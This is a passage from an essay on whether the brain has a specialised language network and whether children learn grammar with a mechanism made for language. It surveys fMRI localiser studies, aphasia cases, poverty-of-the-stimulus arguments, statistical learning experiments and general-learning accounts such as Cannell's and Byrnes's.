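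Researchers can instead find the language areas in each person separately. For a few minutes in the scanner, the participant reads sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake", alternating with strings of invented words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve looking at letters and working out how they sound, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels. For each voxel, the researchers subtract the response to the invented words from the response to the sentences. They keep the voxels that show a large difference and lie in the broad regions where most people show one.

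Researchers call this quick test a localiser. After using it to choose the voxels, they measure how the same voxels respond while the same person does something else. They measure the voxels' response to sentences with scans that were not used to choose them, because otherwise chance fluctuations would inflate the figure.

The exact materials used to locate language areas matter little. Comparing brain responses to speech and to the same speech played backwards, or to a familiar language and an unfamiliar one, identifies much the same areas of the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas make up the language network. Its layout differs between people but is stable within a person. For example, maps from one volunteer scanned twice, nearly five years apart, look very similar.

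### Sums, music and computer code

Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher located the language areas in each participant, then measured how those areas responded to the activities that earlier studies had most often linked to them. Participants did mental arithmetic, briefly held information in memory, did tasks that required ignoring misleading information, and listened to music. Where a task had an easy and a hard version, an area that contributed to it should have responded more strongly to the hard one. The language areas responded little or not at all to any of these activities.

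Later experiments added many more comparisons, including faces, gestures and picture stories about what other people believe. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev report that the network's average response to language is at least twice its response to anything else. Two is the lowest ratio in the set; if it were typical, it would be unimpressive for a system that serves only language. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports a response of 0.42 when people sorted objects into categories, compared with about 1.9 on the same scale when they read sentences. Sorting objects produced no more activity than reading invented words.

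*Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand* examined ten language regions, some of them on the right side of the brain. Making a non-linguistic task harder did not increase activity in any of them, and it reduced activity in five.

Computer code is a more demanding comparison, because it has a vocabulary and a grammar and programmers read it. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, tested people on Python, which is text-based, and ScratchJr, which uses pictures. They compared each with sentences describing the same problems. The language network responded strongly to the sentences, and weakly or not at all to the code. Another study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with at least five years' experience.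 The areas they used for code overlapped with those they used for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics, but were distinct from the language network.

### A network for difficult tasks

The areas that do respond to code belong to the multiple-demand network, which lies mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Its activity depends more on how hard a task is than on what the task is about. It responds to both "601 − 3 + 2" and "Subtract three from six hundred and one, then add two", whereas the language network responds only to the version in words.

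When people simply read or listen, sentences that are harder to analyse increase activity in the language network but usually have little or no effect on the general-purpose multiple-demand network. The multiple-demand network becomes active when the experimenter adds a task, such as answering a question about the sentence. Experiments with such tasks could therefore easily give the impression that language itself relies on general-purpose areas.

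The two networks lie close together. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, contains patches that respond quite specifically to language, surrounded by others that respond to many kinds of task. Researchers had argued for decades about whether the area was for language or for general control, and both sides were partly right.

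The multiple-demand network does become active when speech is distorted, speeded up or strongly accented. Its activity might therefore be the independent evidence Fodor needed to show when his backup system takes over. But it may only mean that listeners are concentrating harder while the language network processes the speech as usual.

### Calculating without grammar

A brain area can be active during a task without contributing anything the task requires. For example, the language network responds to some extent when people judge the meaning of pictures. But people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can make these judgements as well as anyone else, so the task does not seem to depend on that activity.

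In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Their grammar was so impaired that they could not reliably tell who did what in sentences like "The dog found the hiker". Yet they could subtract, where the order of the numbers matters much as word order does in that sentence, and they could solve problems with brackets, where one calculation sits inside another. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier reported on a man with a similar loss of grammar who could still work out that another person held a false belief.

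Most patients do not show such a clear separation. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that, in several series of patients, those with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, also had the worst trouble with numbers. This is weaker evidence for a shared system than it appears, because a large stroke damages neighbouring areas together, so someone may lose two abilities that depend on different tissue. If both abilities depended on the same system, it would be much harder to explain how anyone could keep one and lose the other.

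Damage to the multiple-demand network impairs reasoning and the control of attention while sparing language. This is evidence against the idea that language is the more fragile ability, the first to fail when any general-purpose system is damaged.

The men in Varley's study had learned arithmetic before their strokes, presumably with a good deal of help from language. Their performance therefore shows that an adult can calculate without a working grammar, but not whether anyone could learn to do so without one.

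### How the network compares with Fodor's module

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev conclude that the language network is a "natural kind", a real division of the brain rather than a grouping researchers made for convenience. They argue that it stores knowledge of words and grammar and uses that knowledge to get from words to meanings and back. Some of its properties match Fodor's description better than others.

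Fodor classed the language module as an input system. The language network responds to speech, writing and signing, but it is also active when people speak or type. Speakers start from a meaning and look for words, so a system that only analysed input would have nothing to analyse. The network seems to store knowledge that both speakers and listeners use, which is closer to Chomsky's idea of the language faculty as a body of information than to Fodor's idea of a mechanism for perception.

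Fodor's module also covers everything from sounds to sentences, but the brain seems to divide this work. An area in the upper part of the temporal lobe responds much more strongly to speech than to other sounds, and equally strongly whether or not the listener knows the language. It apparently identifies speech sounds and passes the results to the language network. If word knowledge alters the analysis of sounds, as Luthra and colleagues argue, one specialised brain system may be influencing another. Fodor could still count the two systems as parts of a single module, but their different responses don't support that grouping.

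Within the language network, no area seems to handle grammar alone. Every area responds more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to lists of words than to lists of invented ones. Invented words also produce a stronger response when arranged grammatically, as in "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves", than when listed. Each area therefore deals with both words and their arrangement. Frazier's grammar-only first stage could still exist as a brief period of activity in areas that then use meaning. An fMRI signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, so it would not reveal a stage lasting a fraction of a second.

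### Is the method circular?

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject the idea that a distinct brain network serves only language. They call the localiser "tautological", because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. They add that averaging within the chosen areas exaggerates the specialisation, and that lists of sentences presented in a scanner hardly resemble everyday conversation.

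The method would be circular if the researchers had tested the areas only with sentences and invented words. But choosing voxels that respond more to sentences than to invented words does not determine how they will respond to sums. The localiser would also select an area that processes every kind of meaningful material, but that area would respond to pictures too. Researchers found a similar case further back in the brain, in the angular gyrus. They originally included an area there in the network because it responds more to sentences than to invented words, but removed it after finding that it responds strongly to meaningful things other than language.

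Researchers can also find the network without comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to anything else. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* grouped parts of each person's brain whose activity rose and fell together. After three earlier rounds, the procedure was tried on five more people and found a language network in all five, close beside several other networks. According to Nautilus' *We may have finally identified the brain's language network*, a more recent study did something similar with scans of people doing many tasks, from reading aloud to matching coloured squares.

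In reply to the complaint about averaging, Fedorenko (2025) wrote that each language area contains tens of voxels, not the tens of thousands that Drijvers and colleagues mention, and that single voxels also respond consistently to language. As for everyday conversation, the network responds to stories, dialogues and films as well as to isolated sentences.

Drijvers and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that language affects activity almost everywhere in the brain. They ask whether the language network would understand a text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat. It very probably would not, but Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev don't claim that it would. On their account, other systems must use the network's output, and those systems also respond to pictures, films or numbers. An area can carry information about a sentence without being specific to language, just as the parts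 of the brain that plan a journey may use visual information without being part of the visual system.

### Preference and exclusive use

Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, accept that there is a language network but object to relying so heavily on fMRI to show that it is selective. They also think that treating the network as uniform oversimplifies it.

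A stronger fMRI response to language does not prove that a brain region serves only language. Each voxel contains an enormous number of neurons, so a weak response to pictures could mean that all of them are responding weakly or that a few are doing important work on pictures. fMRI cannot distinguish these possibilities. Evidence from brain damage can help, so patients with aphasia who still understand pictures are very important to the case for a specialised system. But strokes do not follow the boundaries of the language network, and few patients had an earlier scan showing exactly where their language areas were. The case is therefore strongest when language is compared with arithmetic and reasoning, where imaging and studies of brain damage both support it, and weaker for activities that researchers have tested only in the scanner.

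The network is also less uniform than it appears in scans. Recordings from inside the skull show that some groups of neurons respond to single words and others to stretches of several words, with both kinds scattered throughout the network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev accept this, but reply that neurons can do different jobs within language and still all work on language. That seems a fair reply to the objection about uniformity, but the limits of fMRI remain.

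Michael Anderson made a more general objection in 2010. He argued that most sizeable areas of the brain take part in many different kinds of task, so the brain builds new abilities largely by reusing old parts in new combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of his examples. An area that neuroscientists once thought was only for recognising faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area helps to recognise and plan actions as well as to produce speech. Anderson concluded that the systems for perception and language do not have dedicated brain areas.

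The localiser provides a good answer for Broca's area. If language patches and general-purpose patches lie side by side, two experiments can both report activity in "Broca's area" even though they engaged different tissue. Any survey that compares experiments by an area's name or average position will then find reuse where there may be none. Anderson's idea could still hold in general, because areas that now serve only language may have done something else earlier in evolution or in a person's life, and tests on adults would not detect it.

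Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, stress that no single area of the cortex can account for language, which depends on how widespread areas interact and on the fibres that connect them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked in artificial networks for a similar division between knowledge of a language and its use. They cite Forkel and Hagoort among those who doubt that the two can be separated at all.

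Much of this disagreement is about what to call language. Following a conversation means connecting one sentence with the next, and most people would regard that as part of understanding language. The language network responds no more strongly to a connected passage than to the same number of unrelated sentences, and other networks, which people also use to follow the plots of films, seem to make the connections. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev admit that "language" is only an approximate label for what their network does. A system specific to language in their sense handles words and sentences, which is much less than a person needs for a conversation. Even the areas specific to language extend beyond the frontal and temporal lobes. MIT's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought* describes others, including some in the cerebellum, that bring the total to about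 5 per cent of the brain's volume.

### Shallow outputs

Fodor expected a language module's outputs to be shallow. Similarly, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language network produces a rough version of a sentence's meaning, based only on how people use words. To understand the sentence more deeply, on their view, the brain has to pass this rough meaning on to systems that represent other minds, physical objects and places.

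Casto and colleagues support the first part of the proposal with Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The language network responds as strongly to nonsense like this as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". They infer that knowledge of the world does not constrain the interpretations the network builds. They point out that this would be useful, because people often have to understand sentences that are surprising or false.

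The inference is open to question because the strength of a response measures only the amount of activity, and two quite different interpretations could require the same amount. An implausible sentence might also lead to a poorer interpretation but take more effort to process, leaving total activity the same. Plausibility could therefore affect what the network represents even if it doesn't change the network's overall activity.

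The evidence that the language system passes information to other systems is good in one case, thinking about other people's beliefs. When people read about what someone believes, a group of brain areas, including one at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes, becomes active at the point where the text mentions the belief. The same areas respond to silent films that require viewers to think about a character's beliefs. Evidence for other systems is weaker. Passages about places seem to engage areas that people use to find their way around, but nobody knows whether a written description of a face engages the area that responds to seen faces. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no such effects.

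Casto and colleagues also use "shallow" differently from Fodor, who meant that an output took little computation and was fairly general in content. The meanings they describe are richer than a grammatical analysis, since they appear to be similar for paraphrases and even translations of a sentence. They call these meanings shallow because they come only from experience of language. A module in Fodor's sense could probably produce them if its own database contained the patterns of word use they depend on.

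But beliefs could still affect a system with shallow outputs. Casto and colleagues think information probably flows into the language network as well as out of it, and they cite evidence that listeners use what they see and what they know about the world. The adults who saw a second apple and stopped looking at the empty towel are an example. Their language networks may have processed only language, but used information about the apples to do so. Tests with sums and music show what activates the network, but they cannot show whether beliefs affect its processing, because they do not vary what people believe.

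### Specialisation and experience

Reading, the earlier example of a specialised system that people acquire by learning, also has its own area in the brain, a patch on the underside of the left temporal lobe that responds more to strings of letters than to other things practised readers see. It develops as people learn to read, and letters from a script they haven't learned, such as Hebrew, produce little activity there. Damage to it can leave a person unable to recognise written words but still able to speak, write and recognise objects. The language network's specialisation could likewise have come from experience, without a mechanism made for learning language.

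The language network appears early. In 2024, Kelly Hiersche and colleagues reported scanning children between almost three and nine years old while they listened to speech and while they did a task that involved remembering locations. The children's language areas already responded to speech and were unaffected by the difficulty of the memory task, while the multiple-demand network showed the reverse. The same year, Ola Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues described scans of 273 children aged four to sixteen. The four-year-olds' responses to language were already as concentrated in the left hemisphere as adults' are, although responses continued to grow stronger with age.

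These findings count against the idea that language starts out in the general-purpose network and moves to its own areas only after many years of practice. They provide much less evidence about the first three years, when children do most of the learning that the dispute is about. A three-year-old has already heard millions of words, and scans at that age cannot separate the effects of that experience from the brain's initial preparation for language. The language network is usually on the left, but this doesn't prove that only that tissue is suitable, since the network can develop on the right after early damage.

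## Do children learn language with a mechanism made for language?

The best-known argument that children learn language with a mechanism made for it is based on comparing what children know about language with what they have heard.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Suppose a child is working out how English turns statements into questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and "The girl in the red dress is smiling" becomes "Is the girl in the red dress smiling?" At least two rules fit these examples. One is to move the first "is" to the front of the sentence, and another is to move the main clause's "is" to the front.

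The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the "is" of the main clause produces "Is the man who is tall happy?" To move the correct "is", a child has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single phrase, so linguists call this rule structure-dependent. Children apparently don't adopt the other rule, although it seems simpler because it only requires finding the first "is".

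Chomsky made examples like this famous. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, set out the reasoning in steps, which here come to the following:

1. Children say "Is the man who is tall happy?" and avoid "Is the man who tall is happy?"
2. To do this, they must have learned the main-clause rule.
3. What they hear is not enough, by itself, to lead a reasonable learner to that rule.
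4. So they need some more abstract knowledge to guide them, such as the knowledge that rules of grammar apply to phrases and not to positions in a string of words.
5. They could not have learned this abstract knowledge, or not early enough.
6. So it is innate.

The conclusion leaves open whether the innate knowledge is specific to language. People also organise plans, families and companies hierarchically, and children might be born ready to find hierarchy anywhere. Chomsky made the stronger claim that the knowledge belongs to the language faculty.

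Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested the first step in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987). They got thirty children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind, for instance whether the boy who was watching Mickey Mouse was happy. The children made many mistakes, such as "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but they never moved the wrong "is".

Children may avoid that error because English speakers hardly ever say "who watching" or "who tall". A child who simply avoided unfamiliar pairs of words would not need to know anything about phrases. In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) tested six- and seven-year-olds with other verbs, including "can", and occasionally heard errors such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?", in which the pair "who run" is ordinary. Children of that age got only about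 65 per cent of complex questions right.

The third step has held up better, at least as a claim about direct evidence. Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found only one yes/no question that contained a relative clause like "who is tall".

Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, think the debate has focused too much on which strings of words children accept (*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, 2011). They prefer examples about meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and can't mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" can't be about a hiker who was lost, even though everyone can see that this would be the sensible meaning. A theory of learning has to explain how children come to know that a sentence lacks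 a particular meaning when nobody tells them.

### Learning that sentences have phrases

Perfors and colleagues rejected the fifth step. They asked whether an ideal learner with no initial preference for phrases could learn to prefer them from ordinary speech to a child.

The speech came from recordings of adults talking to a boy called Adam when he was between two and five. The researchers left out the most complicated sentences and replaced each remaining word with its category, so that "Eagles can fly" became "noun, auxiliary, verb". This left 21,671 utterances, which followed 2,336 different patterns. The researchers compared grammars that could produce all the patterns. Hierarchical grammars build sentences out of phrases, which may contain other phrases. Linear grammars build sentences one word at a time, from one end to the other.

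They scored each grammar by a standard rule of probability:

*P*(*G*, *T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *G*) × *P*(*G* | *T*) × *P*(*T*).

Here *D* is the speech, *G* is a particular grammar and *T* is its type. *P*(*T*) was the same for every type, so the learner began with no preference for hierarchy. *P*(*G* | *T*) is higher for simpler grammars. *P*(*D* | *G*) is higher for grammars that fit the speech closely without allowing many sentences that nobody said. The table gives the logarithms of these probabilities for four of the grammars the researchers wrote by hand. The best total is closest to zero.

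| Grammar | Rules | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every pattern | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Any category may follow any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best linear grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best hierarchical grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits the data perfectly but is enormous, while the grammar that allows anything is tiny but fits badly. The hierarchical grammar does better than the linear one because it can describe a phrase once and use it anywhere in a sentence, whereas the linear grammar needs new rules for each position. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 101 makes the hierarchical grammar more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the linear one. One hour of speech from when Adam was two was enough to favour the hierarchical grammar. That grammar could also produce "Can eagles that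 are alive fly?", although the data contained no question of that form, and it could not produce the ungrammatical "Are eagles that alive can fly?"

This learner started with the ability to sort words into categories and to represent both hierarchical and linear grammars, and with a preference for simple ones. The researchers also supplied the main candidate grammars, whereas a child would have to search for a good one. The learner strongly preferred linear grammars when it counted every repetition of an utterance, but preferred hierarchical ones when it counted each pattern only once. Hierarchical grammars also did better in a more elaborate model where speakers sometimes reuse whole stored sentences such as "How's it going?" Perfors and colleagues think a learner could have general reasons to count in this way, but they admit that it is hard to say.

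Berwick and colleagues reply that a language could have phrases without rules that refer to them. Its speakers might treat "the man who is tall" as a phrase and still form questions by moving the first "is". The grammars in the study had no rules for turning statements into questions, so the study never compared the two rules that the argument is about. This objection is correct, but the study still undermines the fifth step as people usually state it, because it took less speech to establish that sentences consist of nested phrases than to establish the detailed rules of English. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) reached a more general result, that an ideal learner, which has more time and computing power than a child, could identify any of a wide class of languages purely from samples.

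Several proposals try to get closer to what a child might do, and the simplest uses pairs of neighbouring words. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen calculated how often words follow one another in speech to children, and used these frequencies to choose between right and wrong versions of 100 questions. They chose correctly for 96. Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues later found that this worked because "who is" is a common pair, but it is common because adults ask questions like "Who is that?", which contain no relative clause. When Berwick and colleagues marked the "who" and "that" of relative clauses as separate words, the score on the same questions fell to 69.

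Children might instead combine larger patterns. A child who has learned "Is [thing] [action]ing?" and "the [thing] who's [property]" could insert one into the other and get "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" In *Teaching the unlearnable*, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) trained 122 children aged four to six on simple questions. They also trained one group on phrases like "the bird who's sad" and the other on phrases like "the sad bird". If children combine patterns, the first group should have become better at complex questions. Overall it did not, though it made fewer errors like "Is the crocodile who's hot is eating?" Many of the children could evidently already form complex questions before the training, so the experiment was a poor test of the idea.

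Fitz and Chang (2017) proposed that children get the structure of complex questions from the meaning they want to express. A child who wants to know whether the tall man is happy already has a thought in which "tall" describes the man and "happy" is what the child is asking about. They built a network that learned to turn structured meanings like this into sentences. It learned to produce complex questions without having encountered any, and while learning it made the same kinds of errors as children, in similar amounts. This account leaves open where structured thoughts come from, but nothing suggests that they are peculiar to language.

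Word meanings may also help children learn which noun a verb agrees with. English verbs agree with their subjects, but a learner might wrongly conclude that they agree with the nearest noun, which is usually the subject. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, suggest that learners notice which words tend to occur together. In "the dog on the couch barks", "barks" probably goes with "dog", since dogs bark and couches don't. Hobbs and McCoy trained small networks on artificial sentences in which the verb always agreed with both the subject and the nearest noun, and varied how strongly each verb favoured certain subjects. A verb's *r*th most common subject had a probability proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α near 0, any subject was equally likely and the pairings gave no clue, while with a very high α, a network could memorise the few pairings it met. Networks reliably learned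 the correct rule when α was about 1.4, where the second most common subject turns up 38 per cent as often as the first. Speech to children appears to fall within the range that works.

This makes the third step harder to defend, because evidence for a rule can come from sentences that are not examples of it, but it doesn't prove that children learn without innate knowledge of grammar. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, add that innate knowledge might not save a child much work. A child born with the concept of a noun phrase would still have to work out which of the sounds they hear form one, and a method that could do that might also be enough to learn the concept.

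### Finding words in a stream of syllables

In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport provided the best-known evidence of general learning in language acquisition. Speakers do not pause between words, so infants have to discover where each one starts. They could use the fact that syllables follow one another more predictably within a word than across a word boundary.

The researchers played eight-month-olds two minutes of flat, synthesised speech. It consisted of four invented words, "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi", in random order and without pauses. Each word occurred 45 times, and never twice in a row. The probability that one syllable follows another is

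*P*(*y* | *x*) = (number of times *xy* occurs) ÷ (number of times *x* occurs).

"Go" occurred 45 times and "la" always came next, so the probability of "la" after "go" was 45/45, or 1. "Tu" also occurred 45 times, but any of the three other words could follow it, so "da" came next about 15 times, a probability of 15/45, or one third.

| Test item | First to second syllable | Second to third syllable |
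|---|---|---|
| "pabiku", a word | 1 | 1 |
| "tudaro", the end of one word and the start of another | 1/3 | 1 |

Infants then listened longer to items like "tudaro" (7.6 seconds on average) than to the words (6.8 seconds), as infants often do with something less familiar. They had heard the word "pabiku" three times as often as "tudaro", so they might have been responding to how common the whole sequence was. Two years later the same researchers made two of the words twice as frequent as the others. A sequence that spanned those two words was then as common as the rarer words, and infants could still tell such sequences from the rarer words.

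Saffran and colleagues got similar results in 1999 with musical tones in place of syllables. In 2002 Natasha Kirkham and colleagues found that infants as young as two months notice such regularities in a series of coloured shapes. Cotton-top tamarins, a species of small monkey, can notice them in syllables. The ability is therefore not reserved for language. It is less certain that a single mechanism is responsible in every case, since adults who are good at the task with syllables are not reliably good at it with shapes, and separate mechanisms could carry out the same kind of calculation. The ability is also not enough on its own for learning a language, since tamarins have it and no monkey has learned one.

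In 2018, Phillip Hamrick, Jarrad Lum and Michael Ullman combined 16 studies of older learners, with 665 participants in total, that had compared people's language with their performance on tests of two general memory systems. Declarative memory stores facts and events. Procedural memory gradually acquires skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle. People with better declarative memory knew more words. Children's command of grammar in their first language correlated mostly with procedural memory. Adults learning a foreign language seemed to rely on declarative memory for grammar at first, and on procedural memory once they had more experience.

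These are correlations, and a general advantage such as good concentration would raise a child's scores on most tests, but it would not explain why vocabulary correlates with one kind of memory and children's grammar with the other. This pattern would be expected if language learning uses systems that people also use for many other things. The studies did not look for an additional mechanism that only language uses, so they don't rule one out.

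### Evidence for something special

Children's language ability often doesn't match their general ability, although it ought to if they learned language with the abilities they use for everything else. About 7 per cent of children have developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language that hearing loss, brain injury or general intellectual disability does not explain. English-speaking children with the disorder may go on saying "he walk" for years after other children have stopped.

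The disorder is seldom confined to language, however. Many of these children are also clumsy or slow to learn sequences of movements, which would make sense if their procedural memory were weak. The most famous case is the KE family in Britain, in which about half the members over three generations had severe trouble with speech and grammar. In 2001 researchers traced this to a single gene, FOXP2. Newspapers called it a grammar gene, although the affected relatives also had difficulty coordinating movements of their mouths and faces, and mice and songbirds have versions of the same gene.

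Deaf children in Nicaragua provide more impressive evidence. Before the late 1970s, most lived apart from one another and communicated with their families by gesture. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children developed a sign language of their own in the playground and on the buses. Younger children who arrived later made it more systematic. In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a character rolls down a hill. When hearing Nicaraguans gestured, they usually showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and so did many of the first group of signers. Later groups mostly made one sign for rolling and another for descending, which divided the event into parts they could recombine, although nobody had shown them a language that did so.

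These children clearly contributed something that was not in what they saw, but it need not have been knowledge of grammar. In 2008 Simon Kirby and colleagues taught adults invented words for moving coloured shapes, then used each learner's answers, mistakes included, as the lessons for the next. Within ten generations the words could acquire regular parts for colour and movement. Passing a language from one learner to another tends to make it systematic, because people forget the irregular parts. The comparison is not exact, because the adults already knew a language and the Nicaraguan children did not. Deaf children who grow up with no other signers also invent gestures with some consistent order, but not a full language, so whatever children contribute seems to need a community to develop into one.

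The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, whose language abilities are much stronger than his other abilities, the reverse of the pattern in children with a language disorder. He cannot live independently and does badly on most nonverbal tests of intelligence, but he has some command of at least fifteen languages. Smith and Tsimpli taught him Berber, a North African language, which he picked up quickly and with delight. They also taught him Epun, an invented language that breaks rules all human languages are thought to follow. Epun speakers negate a sentence by changing its word order, without a word for "not", and emphasise a sentence by adding an ending to its third word, whatever that word is.

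Four students of ordinary ability also learned Epun, for comparison. They worked out how to form negative sentences, which Christopher didn't. This is what one would expect if they could treat Epun as a puzzle while he could rely only on his gift for language. But the students also failed to discover the third-word rule, although they could easily count to three. Perhaps people don't think to count words when they see a task as language learning. That would be a bias towards structure-dependent rules, but in adults it could be a habit formed by a lifetime of using such rules.

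Christopher is one man, and his poor reasoning might have kept him from learning any odd rule. His gift is also mainly for vocabulary and word endings, which he learns astonishingly fast, while his sentences in other languages tend to follow English patterns. Hamrick and colleagues would attribute what he does best largely to memory.

People can learn impossible rules, meaning rules of a kind found in no human language, if someone teaches them explicitly. In a 2003 study, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues scanned the brains of German speakers while they learned rules that used Italian or Japanese words. Some rules were real and others were impossible, such as placing the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. Participants became about as accurate with the impossible rules as with the real ones. Activity in part of Broca's area rose as they improved on the real rules but fell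 as they improved on the impossible ones.

Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, take this to mean that people, like artificial networks, can master both kinds of rule, but that they treat the impossible kind as general problem-solving. The results fit that reading but do not establish it, because Musso and colleagues did not locate each participant's language areas separately, and Broca's area contains general-purpose patches beside the language ones. The participants were also adults with decades of experience of German, which might have left their language system suited only to familiar types of rule. To show that the preference is innate, researchers would need to find it in learners without that experience, but it would be unethical to raise a child on Epun.

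### Modules as a product of development

The British psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that adults' specialised systems, or modules, are the result of development, so infants need not have them. On her account, an infant's brain has slight biases, so that one area may be a little better than others at, say, processing rapid sequences of sound. That area handles more and more of the speech processing and gradually becomes specialised for it, as another area does for print.

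A developmental disorder is a poor guide to innate modules. A stroke can take grammar from an adult whose language system was already complete, whereas an unusual gene affects how a child's whole brain develops from the start. Williams syndrome, in which some genes are missing, once seemed to leave language intact in people with low general ability. But Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that infants with the syndrome are as late to understand words as infants with Down syndrome, and overtake them only later. If the gene loss had spared a ready-made language module, the infants with Williams syndrome should have been ahead from the beginning.

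Children who lose the usual language areas around birth allow a more direct test. If only that tissue can support language, their language should be as impaired as that of adults with the same damage. In 2022 Newport and colleagues reported on 15 young people who had suffered a large stroke in the left hemisphere around birth. Their language abilities were in the normal range, and the areas active when they listened to sentences were on the right side of the brain.

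The same year, Greta Tuckute and colleagues described a woman who had grown up without a left temporal lobe and whose vocabulary was far above average. Her language network was also on the right. Her left frontal lobe was undamaged but contained no language areas, only general-purpose ones. The frontal language areas seem not to develop by themselves, and may need a working temporal area on the same side to connect with.

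These cases rule out a language mechanism that depends on one particular part of the left hemisphere, and Karmiloff-Smith's account predicts them. They are weaker evidence against innate preparation in general, because language in these brains developed in the mirror image of its usual location. This suggests that both hemispheres start with areas suited to language, through their connections or in some other way. Whether an area that is merely well suited to language at birth counts as "made for language" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. Karmiloff-Smith called this kind of initial suitability a domain-relevant bias, to distinguish it from a bias that works only for a single domain.

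### The universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) presents an extreme form of the general-learning view. Cannell hypothesizes that every important mental procedure is learned, and that evolution supplied only the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits. He contrasts this with the "evolved modularity" of evolutionary psychology, in which most mental procedures are innate and learning mainly adjusts them.

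Much of the evidence concerns how readily one part of the brain takes over the work of another. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the area that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual areas do, and the animals could use the area to see. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. Cannell also argued that genes can specify every connection in a worm with a few hundred nerve cells, but not in a human brain, so they must build large areas by repeating a simple pattern, and learning must supply the details.

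There are good reasons to doubt the strongest form of this claim. Cannell conceded that the rewired area worked less well than a normal visual one. The ferret experiments also show only that an area for one sense can serve another, and both senses require finding patterns in a stream of signals from outside. Areas that look the same may also work differently. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that a large artificial network could contain two separate smaller ones, with a switch that sends each kind of input to the right one, and that someone observing the network's behavior might not notice.

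The argument from economy is weaker than it seems, because a small amount of innate information can be very specific. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment with honeybees, which tell one another where food is by dancing at an angle that depends on the position of the sun. The experimenters let young bees out only in the late afternoon. On their first cloudy morning, the bees danced as if they knew that the hidden sun was on the opposite side of the sky, where they had never seen it. A bee's brain has only about a million nerve cells, yet bees inherit a roughly correct expectation of how the sun moves. Infants could likewise inherit a few useful expectations about language without needing much genetic information.

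Chimpanzees are a further difficulty, because their brains have much the same layout as human ones, but those that people have raised at home and taught to sign have not acquired anything like a human grammar. Cannell could reply that a human brain is about three times as large, or that chimpanzees do not find the same things rewarding. The second reply makes the account less general, since success at language would then depend on an innate interest.

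### Learning with innate goals

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives innate interests a central role in learning. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and provides the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. On this view, squirrels and people have rather similar learning machinery, but a young squirrel's steering subsystem makes it attend to acorns, while a baby's makes it attend to faces and voices.

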